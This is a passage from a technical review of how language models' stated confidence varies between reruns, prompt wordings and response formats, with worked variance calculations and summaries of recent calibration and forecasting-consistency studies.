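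Human probability judgments follow the same pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths explain both with a theory called the Bayesian Sampler. It supposes that the judge has an underlying probability θ for the event but can't read it off directly. Instead the judge draws N imaginary cases, in each of which the event happens with probability θ, and counts the x cases in which it does. The judge then adds β further cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't, as a prior leaning towards 50%, and reports (x + β) / (N + 2β). Since x has mean Nθ and variance Nθ(1−θ), the reports have

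mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1−θ) / (N + 2β)²

With N = 10, β = 1 and θ = 0.5, the mean is 6/12 = 0.5 and the variance is 2.5/144, so the standard deviation is about 0.13. With θ = 0.9, the mean is 10/12 = 0.83 and the variance is 0.9/144, so the standard deviation is about 0.08. More imaginary cases (a larger N) reduce both the spread and the pull towards 50%.

| θ | N | Mean report | Standard deviation |
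|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The reports near 0.9 vary less in percentage points but not in log-odds, where the two cases with N = 10 have the same standard deviation, 0.57. Someone comparing rerun noise across items may therefore conclude that the model is more consistent about likely events if they use percentage points, or equally consistent about all events if they use log-odds.

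The upside-down U is weak evidence that models work like the Bayesian Sampler. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1−m), so the variance has to shrink as the mean nears 0 or 1, whatever produces the numbers. Zhu and Griffiths say their results don't clearly favour the Bayesian Sampler over a rival theory in which noise corrupts the imaginary cases. Five repetitions also give only a rough estimate of each event's variance, and the models tested are several generations old.

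Newer forecasting data show less noise. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five independent runs of a forecasting system on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation per question averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 0.10 for at least 94% of the questions. At that level, two runs of one question would typically differ by 4 or 5 percentage points. The Bayesian Sampler with β = 1 and θ = 0.5 would need about 150 imaginary cases to vary so little. The forecasting system breaks each forecast into separate factors, which may reduce the variation, so answers to a plain request for a probability could vary more. The average standard deviation also depends on how many questions had probabilities close to 0 or 1.

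Other studies report stability in ways that don't clearly show how much confidence varies on a single question. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three numerical forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls. That share depends on how much the responses differ from one another. If the values for different responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, repeated calls for the same response would still have a standard deviation of about 4 points. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compares average confidence over six rounds of 10,000 problems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Averages over that many problems are almost bound to agree, because even if each report had independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean would have a standard deviation of only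 0.1 points.

### Rounding and bunching

A model may also look stable because it uses only a few numbers. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3-32B used just eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same tendency, and both models showed it with and without reasoning.

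Rounding to such a coarse scale can either hide noise or amplify it. Suppose a model's confidence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model rounds it to the nearest 5. If the confidence centres on 95%, the model will write "95" in about 99% of runs, and the noise will be almost invisible. If it centres on 92.5%, the model will write "90" half the time and "95" the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points, more than double the original.

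Qwen3-32B's stated confidence shows signs of variation that a single report hides. Averaged over four classification datasets, 92% of its single reports fell on the five most common values. When Merdjanovska and colleagues sampled four responses and averaged their confidences, only 45% of the averages did, so the four responses did not always give the same number. Weighting the digits by their probabilities revealed even finer differences, with 630 distinct values on SST-2 instead of eight.

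The same confidence value can be common across many models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies rate transcripts of earnings calls for qualities such as sentiment and political risk, and state their confidence in each rating. About 30% of the ratings came with a confidence of exactly 0.80. The stated confidence was almost no help in predicting how far a model's rating lay from the consensus of the seven. They didn't run the prompts again, but a model that gives 0.80 this often would probably give it often on repeated runs too.

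Stated confidence can bunch even more on coarser scales and in smaller models. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Google's Gemini gave the top score on a 1-to-5 confidence scale in 91% of its responses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The form of the request also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model facing uncertain scenarios wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it used words. Even in those scenarios, the model put most of the probability on the top number, so reruns would usually have returned it.

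A handful of matching reruns can't establish that a model's stated confidence has no noise. If a model has a 90% chance of writing "95" and a 10% chance of writing "70", five reruns will all give "95" 59% of the time.

### What makes reruns independent

Reruns measure noise properly only if no run can influence another and the rest of the context stays the same, because even unrelated text may affect stated confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same partial solutions with and without additional context, and its stated confidence was lower on average without it. A user who asks a question in a new chat and again at the end of a long one is therefore comparing two different prompts.

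Memory features and reply caches have to be off, as in any retest. A cache that stores only the intermediate calculations from reading the prompt can stay on because the model still writes a new reply, although reusing those calculations may slightly change the arithmetic.

With a fixed random seed, reruns at temperature 1 repeat the same draws, apart from any change due to batching. This is useful for reproducing a result but, like a cache of replies, makes the reruns unsuitable for measuring how confidence varies. Independent reruns need different seeds, or none, and the same model throughout. Lin's workflow for psychological research includes recording the model version, the date of each query and the sampling settings, which makes it possible to notice when a later batch of runs came from an updated model.

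Independent runs of a model still draw on the same knowledge, so agreement among them is not independent evidence that the answer is right. When Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three extra runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

### Reruns of agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by reading files, editing code and running tests. When an agent repeats a task, it takes a new course of action as well as stating its confidence again, and each result shapes its next step. The environment has to start fresh along with the context, because files left over from the first attempt would make the second attempt a different task.

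This makes it important to know when the agent states its confidence. Before the attempt, the question is how likely the agent is to succeed at this task. Afterwards, it is whether this particular piece of work is correct. Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of runs. The right confidence beforehand is 40% every time. An agent that could judge its finished work perfectly would afterwards state 100% in 40% of runs and 0% in the rest, for a standard deviation of 49 points. None of that spread would be noise. An agent with no ability to judge its work should keep saying 40%. Whatever its ability, if its confidence is calibrated on that task both before and after, the average over many runs should be the same:

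confidence before = average confidence after

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agents had less information beforehand. The differences were not always statistically significant.

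Outcomes can also vary when a model repeats the same coding tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They used two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and ran every configuration ten times. The best and worst single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

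The overall scores understate what happens on single tasks, where successes in one run can offset failures in another. Two of the agents had these results over five attempts:

| Tasks | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in an average single run | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Solved every time | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Solved sometimes | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| Never solved | 47.1% | 23.8% |

For more than a third of the tasks, one run of DeepSWE-preview could have succeeded and the next failed. A single outcome is a poor check on an agent's stated confidence before such a task. A stated confidence of 60% may be exactly right even if the agent then fails.

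Newer agents also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports three full runs of a web-development benchmark. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and as with SWE-bench, the overall grade could stay steady while results on single tasks change a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expenses task, but one of them could not repeat it. A third model scored 0.10 in all three runs.

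Agents that analyse data can reach different conclusions from identical data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports three runs per model on each of 20 simulated datasets that contained no real effect. All three runs reached the same yes-or-no conclusion on 80% of the datasets for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B. A user who saw only one run could not tell whether the next would contradict it.

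Because outcomes vary so much, a few runs can also mislead about which tasks are hard. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested an instruction to work out several approaches before choosing one. It seemed to raise success on hard tasks by 4.8 percentage points. But the "hard" label did not hold up in runs that had not been used to assign it, and the gain fell to 0.4 points. A study of whether an agent lowers its confidence on hard tasks could be misled in the same way, so it should use separate runs to identify the hard tasks and to measure confidence.

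## How confidence varies when the wording changes

Researchers can reword up to three parts of a prompt for stated confidence: the instruction to answer, the request for a confidence level, and the question itself. The most detailed recent measurements come from experiments that changed the first or second part and left the question alone. These experiments show how much confidence depends on the text around the question, but not how it changes when a user rephrases the question.

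### Rewording the instruction to answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions from each of four sets: SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (web searches) and PopQA (facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure). The models came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families, and those of known size had between 7 billion and 123 billion parameters. They compared ten ways of estimating confidence. One was stated confidence, and the other nine used token probabilities, readings of the model's internal states or a separately trained model.

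To measure the effect of wording, Xia and colleagues wrote ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". The question stayed exactly the same. Once the model had answered, a second prompt, identical every time, asked how likely the answer was to be correct. With greedy decoding, the differences between the reports should come almost entirely from the instruction. The measure of robustness is

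robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ SD_i

where N is the number of questions and SD_i is the standard deviation of the confidences for question i, taken over the instructions that led to an answer with the same meaning as the first instruction's. A value of 1 means that the confidence never moved. Averaged over the four question sets, stated confidence scored 0.986, so the reports for one question had an average standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points.

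The design makes a high score likely, because when the model stated its confidence, it had the same question, an equivalent answer and the same request, and only the earlier instruction differed. Xia and colleagues suggest this explanation.

The 0.986 score also leaves out every instruction that changed the answer. The share of instructions that led to an equivalent answer was 88% on TriviaQA and 86% on SciQ, but 70% on Natural Questions and only 64% on PopQA. Leaving out the rest is right when measuring a model's confidence in its own answer, but a user who rewords an instruction may get a different answer, and the score doesn't show how stable confidence is in those cases.

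An average standard deviation of 1.4 points could mean that confidence moves slightly on every question, or that it jumps between 0% and 100% on 2.8% of questions and stays fixed on the rest. At least one such jump occurred. Asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 100% five times and 0% five times. Stating 0% confidence in an answer just given is odd enough that it may reflect a misunderstanding of the request rather than real doubt, but either way the number would mislead a user who acted on it.

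### Rewording the request for confidence

In another test, Xia and colleagues varied the request for confidence instead. In five versions, they asked for a number on a scale from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%, and called it a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty". In the other two, they asked the model to choose from 13 expressions ranging from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", once from a plain list and once from lettered options.

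When only the wording of the request for confidence changed, robustness fell to 0.913, ranging from 0.895 on PopQA to 0.928 on SciQ. The average standard deviation was therefore 8.7 points, about six times as large as when the instruction to answer varied. This is an effect of wording on stated confidence, since the question and the answer stayed the same.

Part of the effect comes from converting words into numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost Certain" as 95%, "Highly Likely" as 90% and "Very Good Chance" as 80%. Suppose a model answers all five numerical requests with 100% and the other two with the strongest expression, "Almost Certain". Its confidence has not changed in any meaningful way, but the seven converted reports have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

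The expressions also seem to account for much of the remaining disagreement. Stated confidence correlated more strongly between requests that differed only in the number scale or the key word than between numerical requests and lists of expressions. Larger models' stated confidence stayed fairly stable across the requests. It varied more in models with up to 32 billion parameters, especially with the lettered list.

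For larger models, then, the choice between a 0–1 and a 0–100 scale may matter little. Kim and Kang's main result, which concerns the gap between stated confidence and token probability, also held when the models used a 0–100 scale instead of 0–1. This is weaker evidence that the scale matters little, because the gap could persist even if the stated numbers moved somewhat. Kim and Kang also cite Dai and Wang (2026) as showing that stated confidence does change with the response scale. It is safest to keep one scale throughout a study and to test any change of scale on the model in question.

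### Changing the response task

A larger change is to replace the rating with a different kind of response. In Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, five small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, each faced 3,000 questions. Half were factual questions and half were mathematics problems. The models expressed their confidence in three formats:

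| Format | Response |
|---|---|
| A | A whole number from 0 to 100 |
| B | One of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea" |
| C | Answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing |

Ghosh and colleagues compared the formats by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two formats order the questions by confidence. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Before running the experiment, they registered a minimum of 0.60 for treating stated confidence as a stable property that doesn't depend on the format, and all three pairs of formats fell well below it.

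| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

In the numerical format, 13,121 of the 15,000 reports were 90 or higher. Yet the models still passed on 26.8% of the questions behind those reports. The payoffs make that hard to justify. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

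p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Answering has a positive expected score whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.7 points on average and passing scores 0. A model that states 90% and then passes is either not acting on its stated confidence or not handling the payoffs correctly. The second is quite possible in a model with half a billion parameters.

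The threshold of 0.60 was hard to reach with a format that allows only two responses. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 87% of the questions and 50% on the rest, and passes on 27% of all questions, including every one where it stated 50%. The two formats never put a pair of questions in opposite orders, yet their rank correlation is only 0.64 because so many questions are tied. Coarse formats therefore limit how high the correlation can go, but they don't explain values as low as 0.126 and −0.069.

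The result may not generalise, because all five models are small and belong to one family. One of them, a base model without the usual training to follow instructions, used essentially two of the five labels. Ghosh and colleagues compared the formats with each other but not with a rerun of the same format, so rerun noise may account for some of the disagreement. Their result is a reason not to treat a number, a label and a decision to pass as interchangeable. But they changed the response task rather than the question, so the result does not show that rephrasing a question would disrupt a model's confidence.

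Whether a model declines to answer is a doubtful substitute for its stated confidence in newer models too, because it depends heavily on the instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models PopQA questions, first simply requesting an answer and then explicitly instructing them to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Answered after a plain request | Answered when told to admit uncertainty |
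|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.4% |

A small Llama 3 model given the second instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions. Such swings reflect a policy about when to answer, which can change even if the model's chance of being right stays the same.

Instructions about payoffs may also affect the confidence a model states. Zong and colleagues tested a prompt that described payoffs and principles such as truthfulness and humility. With this prompt, the calibration error of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence across all questions was 0.104, compared with 0.172 for the comparison method, which relied on stated confidence alone. These overall figures don't show how far the confidence moved on any one question, and some of the answers may have changed too.

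### Agreement in level and agreement in ranking

Stated confidence appears fairly stable based on Xia and colleagues' robustness of 0.913, but hardly stable at all based on Ghosh and colleagues' rank correlations. The two results are compatible because robustness depends on how many points the confidence moves, while rank correlation depends on whether the questions stay in the same order when ranked by confidence.

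The table shows two invented cases, each with five items in two formats. The robustness values use Xia and colleagues' formula.

| | Bunched reports | Spread-out reports |
|---|---|---|
| First format | 95, 90, 95, 90, 95 | 95, 80, 65, 50, 35 |
| Second format | 90, 95, 90, 95, 95 | 75, 60, 45, 30, 15 |
| Average difference | 4 points | 20 points |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Correlation | −0.67 | 1.00 |

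When the confidence reports are close together, rewording barely changes them, but four of the five items change rank. When the reports are spread out, rewording lowers every one by 20 points but keeps their order. The first case scores better than the second on robustness but much worse on correlation.

Correlation is so sensitive here because it compares the movement within items with the differences between them. Suppose the confidence in each format is a typical level for the item plus some independent variation. If the typical levels have standard deviation s_items and the variation has standard deviation s_other, the expected correlation between formats is about

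s_items² / (s_items² + s_other²)

When s_other is 3 points, the correlation is 0.98 if the items' typical levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.50 if they have a standard deviation of 3, even though the variation between formats is the same. When a model states confidence of 90% or more on 87% of questions, most items differ so little that a shift of a few points is enough to reorder them.

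Which kind of agreement matters depends on how someone will use the confidence. A user who accepts every answer with at least 70% confidence would accept all five bunched answers under either format, but would accept two of the spread-out answers under the first format and only one under the second. A user with time to check only the two least certain answers would check the same two under either format if the reports were spread out. If the reports were bunched, that user would check the second and fourth answers under one format and the first and third under the other.

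Bunching may not explain all of the difference between the two studies, since they also tested different models and made different changes to the wording. Xia and colleagues found weaker correlations when a request used expressions instead of numbers, especially in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues tested only models smaller than that, and the weak correlation they found between numbers and labels fits the same pattern. A study of wording should report both the average difference in points and the correlation, because neither can be calculated from the other.

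### When the answer changes too

Xia and colleagues tested how confidence responds when the answer changes by keeping the prompt fixed and sampling ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. Two people checked a sample of 200 and approved 97.5% and 96.5% of the groupings.

The first measure, stability, uses the same formula as robustness, but with the standard deviation calculated over the confidences in the largest group of equivalent answers. Stated confidence scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the four question sets, so it hardly changed when the model gave the same answer again.

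The second measure, sensitivity, compares the largest group L with the smallest group S:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ | D(L,S) − D(L,L) |

D(L,S) is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer in L and an answer in S. The formula subtracts D(L,L), the average difference within L, so that ordinary variation among equivalent answers doesn't count. Suppose three equivalent answers have confidences of 95%, 95% and 90%, and a different answer has 70%. The average difference is 23.3 points between the groups and 2.2 points within the larger group, counting each answer's zero difference from itself. The sensitivity is 21.1 points, or 0.21.

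The average sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.03 on SciQ, 0.05 on Natural Questions, 0.07 on PopQA and 0.08 on TriviaQA. So when the model gave a different answer, it typically stated almost the same confidence. If that also holds when a new instruction changes the answer, a user who sees only the second reply will have little indication from its stated confidence that the first reply was different.

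Some other confidence signals behaved differently. The table gives averages on PopQA. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether the answer will be right.

| Signal | Source | Robustness | Sensitivity | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Number the model writes | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | Token probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
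| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| SAPLMA | Probe at the end of the answer | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| P(IK) | Probe at the end of the question | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Stated confidence was the most robust of these five signals and the worst calibrated. P(IK) was well calibrated but had a sensitivity of zero, because the probe reads the model's state before there is an answer and so cannot distinguish between answers to the same question.

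High sensitivity is not always good, because the formula ignores which answer is right. When asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated 100% confidence in "convex" and 0% in the correct answer, "concave lens", yet its sensitivity for that question was 1.00, the maximum.

Xia and colleagues therefore separated cases where the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong from cases where only one was right. A useful signal should differ more when only one is right. The sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.231 to 0.347, but that of stated confidence rose only from 0.084 to 0.089. The models' stated confidence changed slightly when the answer changed, but hardly depended on whether its correctness changed too.

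The wording of an answer can affect the confidence a model states in it. Kim and Kang also used their fixed-answer method on answers they supplied themselves. On TriviaQA, they inserted two correct forms of the same answer, such as a reference answer and a listed alias, and found that stated confidence depended on which form they used. Confidence barely differed between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. An experiment that treats two answers as equivalent may therefore measure differences in confidence caused by their wording.

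Results for token probabilities are poor evidence of how much a model's stated confidence would change. Kim and Kang kept the model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Their token-based score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Large shifts like this are to be expected, because a token's probability depends on the text before it.

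### Rewording the question itself

Most direct evidence on paraphrased questions comes from forecasting, where models state the probability of an event. Accurate paraphrases ask about the same event, so a model is inconsistent if it gives them different probabilities.

In an early test, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, took 104 forecasting questions and had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, removing the invalid ones by hand. One question asked whether the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports would fall below 50% by 2035. A paraphrase asked whether the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports would drop under 50% before 2035. For each question, they recorded the largest gap between any two of the four probabilities:

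largest gap = max |Pr(A_i) − Pr(A_j)|

| Model | Average largest gap | Questions with a gap above 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21 points | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 | 13 points | 12.5% |

The largest gap between wordings overstates how much two of them typically differ. If the four probabilities vary like draws from a normal distribution, the largest gap is on average about 1.8 times the gap between two chosen at random. GPT-4's figure would then correspond to an average gap of about 7 points between two wordings, and GPT-3.5-turbo's to about 12.

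To separate these gaps from random variation between runs, Fluri and colleagues used the median of several runs for each wording and, in a separate check, asked exactly the same question four times. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the gaps above 20 points, so most of the large gaps came from the paraphrasing. However, they accept that they may have missed some paraphrases that a reader could take to describe a different event.

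Prompting the model to put each question into a standard form first, and then answer that version, did not remove the effect. The share of questions with gaps above 20 points rose slightly, to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 14.4% for GPT-4. The models did not always produce the same standard form, and the extra instructions may have disrupted their answers.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced the gap in percentage points with a measure based on betting. They imagine a trader who can bet at prices set by the model's probabilities. If the model gives the same event two different probabilities, the trader can place bets that make a profit whatever happens. For two paraphrases with probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is

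profit = −2 ln( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

The profit is 0 when p and q are equal. Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure if the profit was at least 0.01, which is about what probabilities of 50% and 60% give. A smaller gap is enough near 0% or 100%. For example, 1% and 4% also fail, since the second probability is four times the first.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed on 56% of the paraphrase pairs from forecasting websites and 53% of those based on news articles. Under a second measure, which compares the gap with the sampling error of a simulated forecaster, the failure rates were 61% and 56%. The average profit on the website questions was 0.07, about what a trader could make if the model gave 50% for one wording and 75% for the other. A few very large gaps can dominate that average, so it doesn't describe the typical pair.

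These failure rates do not show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues counted only gaps above 20 points, while a gap of about 10 points or less could count as a failure for o1-mini. Paleka and colleagues also compared single forecasts, so random variation between runs contributed to the failures. All three models are now old. Potash's rewording study used newer models, but variation between runs affects its results too.

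Consistency between paraphrases was an unreliable guide to forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's inconsistency, measured in two ways, with its Brier score. On the website questions, models that were less consistent across paraphrases tended to forecast worse, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.61. On the news questions, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.24. A test of whether the models' conditional probabilities were consistent with one another correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.69 to 0.92. A forecaster can pass every paraphrase test by answering 50% to every question, which is one reason to expect little from these tests alone.

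## Separating rerun noise, wording effects and persistent miscalibration

To separate rerun noise from wording effects, an investigator needs a statistical model of what goes into each report. The usual one treats stated confidence as a sum:

report = overall mean + item + wording + item-by-wording + rerun noise

Suppose a language model's stated confidence averages 80% over a whole study. Its confidence is 10 points higher than that on a question about the capital of Australia. A cautiously worded instruction lowers its confidence by 5 points on every question, and by a further 3 on this one. In one run, chance adds 2 points. The model's stated confidence in that run is then 80 + 10 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 84%.

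A grid of N items, V wordings and R reruns makes it possible to estimate how much each of the five parts varies, whereas a single confidence report is not enough to separate them. In the table, a cell is one item in one wording.

| Term | What it represents | Estimate of its variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun noise | Chance differences between runs of one prompt | Average variance within cells |
| Item-by-wording | Extra effect of a wording on one particular item | Variance of the cell means once item and wording averages are removed, minus rerun/R |
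| Wording | Effect of a wording on all items alike | Variance of the wording means, minus item-by-wording/N and rerun/(NR) |
| Item | Differences in typical confidence between items | Variance of the item means, minus item-by-wording/V and rerun/(VR) |

The subtractions matter because an average of noisy reports still contains some noise. Without the subtractions, every wording would seem to have an effect, even on a model whose reports varied only by chance.

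Subtraction can also produce a negative variance estimate. A true variance can't be negative, so this usually means that it is close to zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative estimates while calculating the remaining terms, then reports them as zero at the end. Messing instead uses restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that estimates all the variances together and handles missing cells better.

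The separate wording term makes sense only if every item uses the same set of wordings, as when the investigator varies the instruction or the request for confidence. Paraphrases of the question itself are specific to each item, so the wording and item-by-wording terms merge into one. When the model states confidence in its own answer, the investigator also has to group the runs by answer first, or a change of answer will be mistaken for noise.

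### One item worked through

This invented grid has one item in three wordings, with four reruns of each:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 80 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 16.7 |
| Wording B | 90 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 16.7 |
| Wording C | 70 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 16.7 |

Within each row, the reports differ from the row mean by 0, 5, 0 and 5 points. The rerun variance is therefore (0² + 5² + 0² + 5²)/3 = 16.7, and the standard deviation is 4.1 points.

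The row means lie 0, 10 and 10 points from the overall mean of 80, so their variance is (0² + 10² + 10²)/2 = 100. Each row mean averages four reports, so rerun noise alone would give it a variance of 16.7/4 = 4.2. The remaining 95.8 is the wording variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Because there is only one item, this figure combines the wording and item-by-wording terms.

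The mean of all the reports has an error of its own. It contains the average of V wording effects and the average of VR draws of rerun noise. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so

variance of the mean = σ²(wording)/V + σ²(rerun)/(VR)

An investigator who can afford 12 runs of this item could divide them in several ways:

| Design | Wording part | Rerun part | Standard deviation of the mean |
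|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 reruns | 95.8 | 1.4 | 9.9 points |
| 3 wordings, 4 reruns each | 31.9 | 1.4 | 5.8 points |
| 12 wordings, 1 run each | 8.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 points |

The rerun part is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. Twelve reruns of one wording give a very precise estimate of the model's stated confidence under that wording, but that confidence may be 10 points away from the model's average over wordings in general.

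Treating the 12 reports in the grid as independent and dividing their overall variance of 86.4 by 12 gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points for their mean, less than half the correct 5.8.

These calculations treat the three wordings as a random sample of the wordings users might write. If the investigator cares only about these three, perhaps because a product uses no others, the differences between them add no error to their average, and only the rerun part of 1.2 points remains. Messing treats items and wordings as random samples but model and temperature as fixed, since researchers usually pick those deliberately.

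Three wordings also give only a rough estimate of how much wordings vary in general. If their effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the row means runs from about 5 to 63 points. Fifty items in the same three wordings would provide 98 independent comparisons for estimating the item-by-wording variance, but the estimate of the shared effect of wording would still depend on three numbers, so estimating that effect well takes more wordings.

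### Why one run per wording is not enough

Suppose the investigator had run each wording once and seen 80, 90 and 70. A model with no rerun noise and large wording effects could produce those numbers, and so could a model that ignores the wording but whose reports vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With single runs, the expected variance between wordings is

σ²(wording) + σ²(rerun)

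and no calculation can divide the total. The distinction matters in practice because more reruns would settle the second model's confidence, but would leave the first model's exactly where it was.

Published estimates of prompt sensitivity often have this limitation. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into one part due to the item and another due to differences across altered prompts. The second part made up as much as half of the total for some models. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe this part as an upper bound on the effect of the alterations. For example, if a model gets an item right 70% of the time under every wording, its results still vary between prompts with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the method would attribute all of it to the prompts.

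Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, avoided the problem by running each prompt 100 times. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle under ten prompts and split the variance in two scores:

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
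| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Chance variation between runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remainder is the effect of particular prompts on particular models. Several of the ten prompts gave different advice, such as adopting a creative persona, so the prompt share is larger than it would be if only the wording had changed. But both columns come from the same replies, and rerun noise accounts for little of the variance in one and much of it in the other. A share measured for accuracy or creativity therefore can't be used as an estimate of the share for stated confidence.

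Rerun noise in confidence also depends on the questions. According to *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), when a Claude model repeatedly rated its confidence on the same question, the standard deviation averaged 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is a 37-fold difference in variance within one model family.

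### A shortcut and its risks

A full grid is expensive, and some researchers measure the two sources separately. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions about values to 12 models. They ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds to measure rerun noise, and ran 30 prompts with different tones and personas to measure sensitivity to wording. Then they compared both with the differences between models:

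noise-to-signal ratio = (SD between seeds + SD between prompts) / SD between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. In those cases, the variation within one model was larger than the between-model variation that researchers want to interpret as cultural.

When the sources are independent, their variances add, so adding their standard deviations overstates the total. For the grid above, the sum of standard deviations is 9.8 + 4.1 = 13.9 points, but the combined standard deviation is √(95.8 + 16.7) = 10.6. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. Their figures for commercial models may instead understate the total, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at settings that allowed no variation between seeds.

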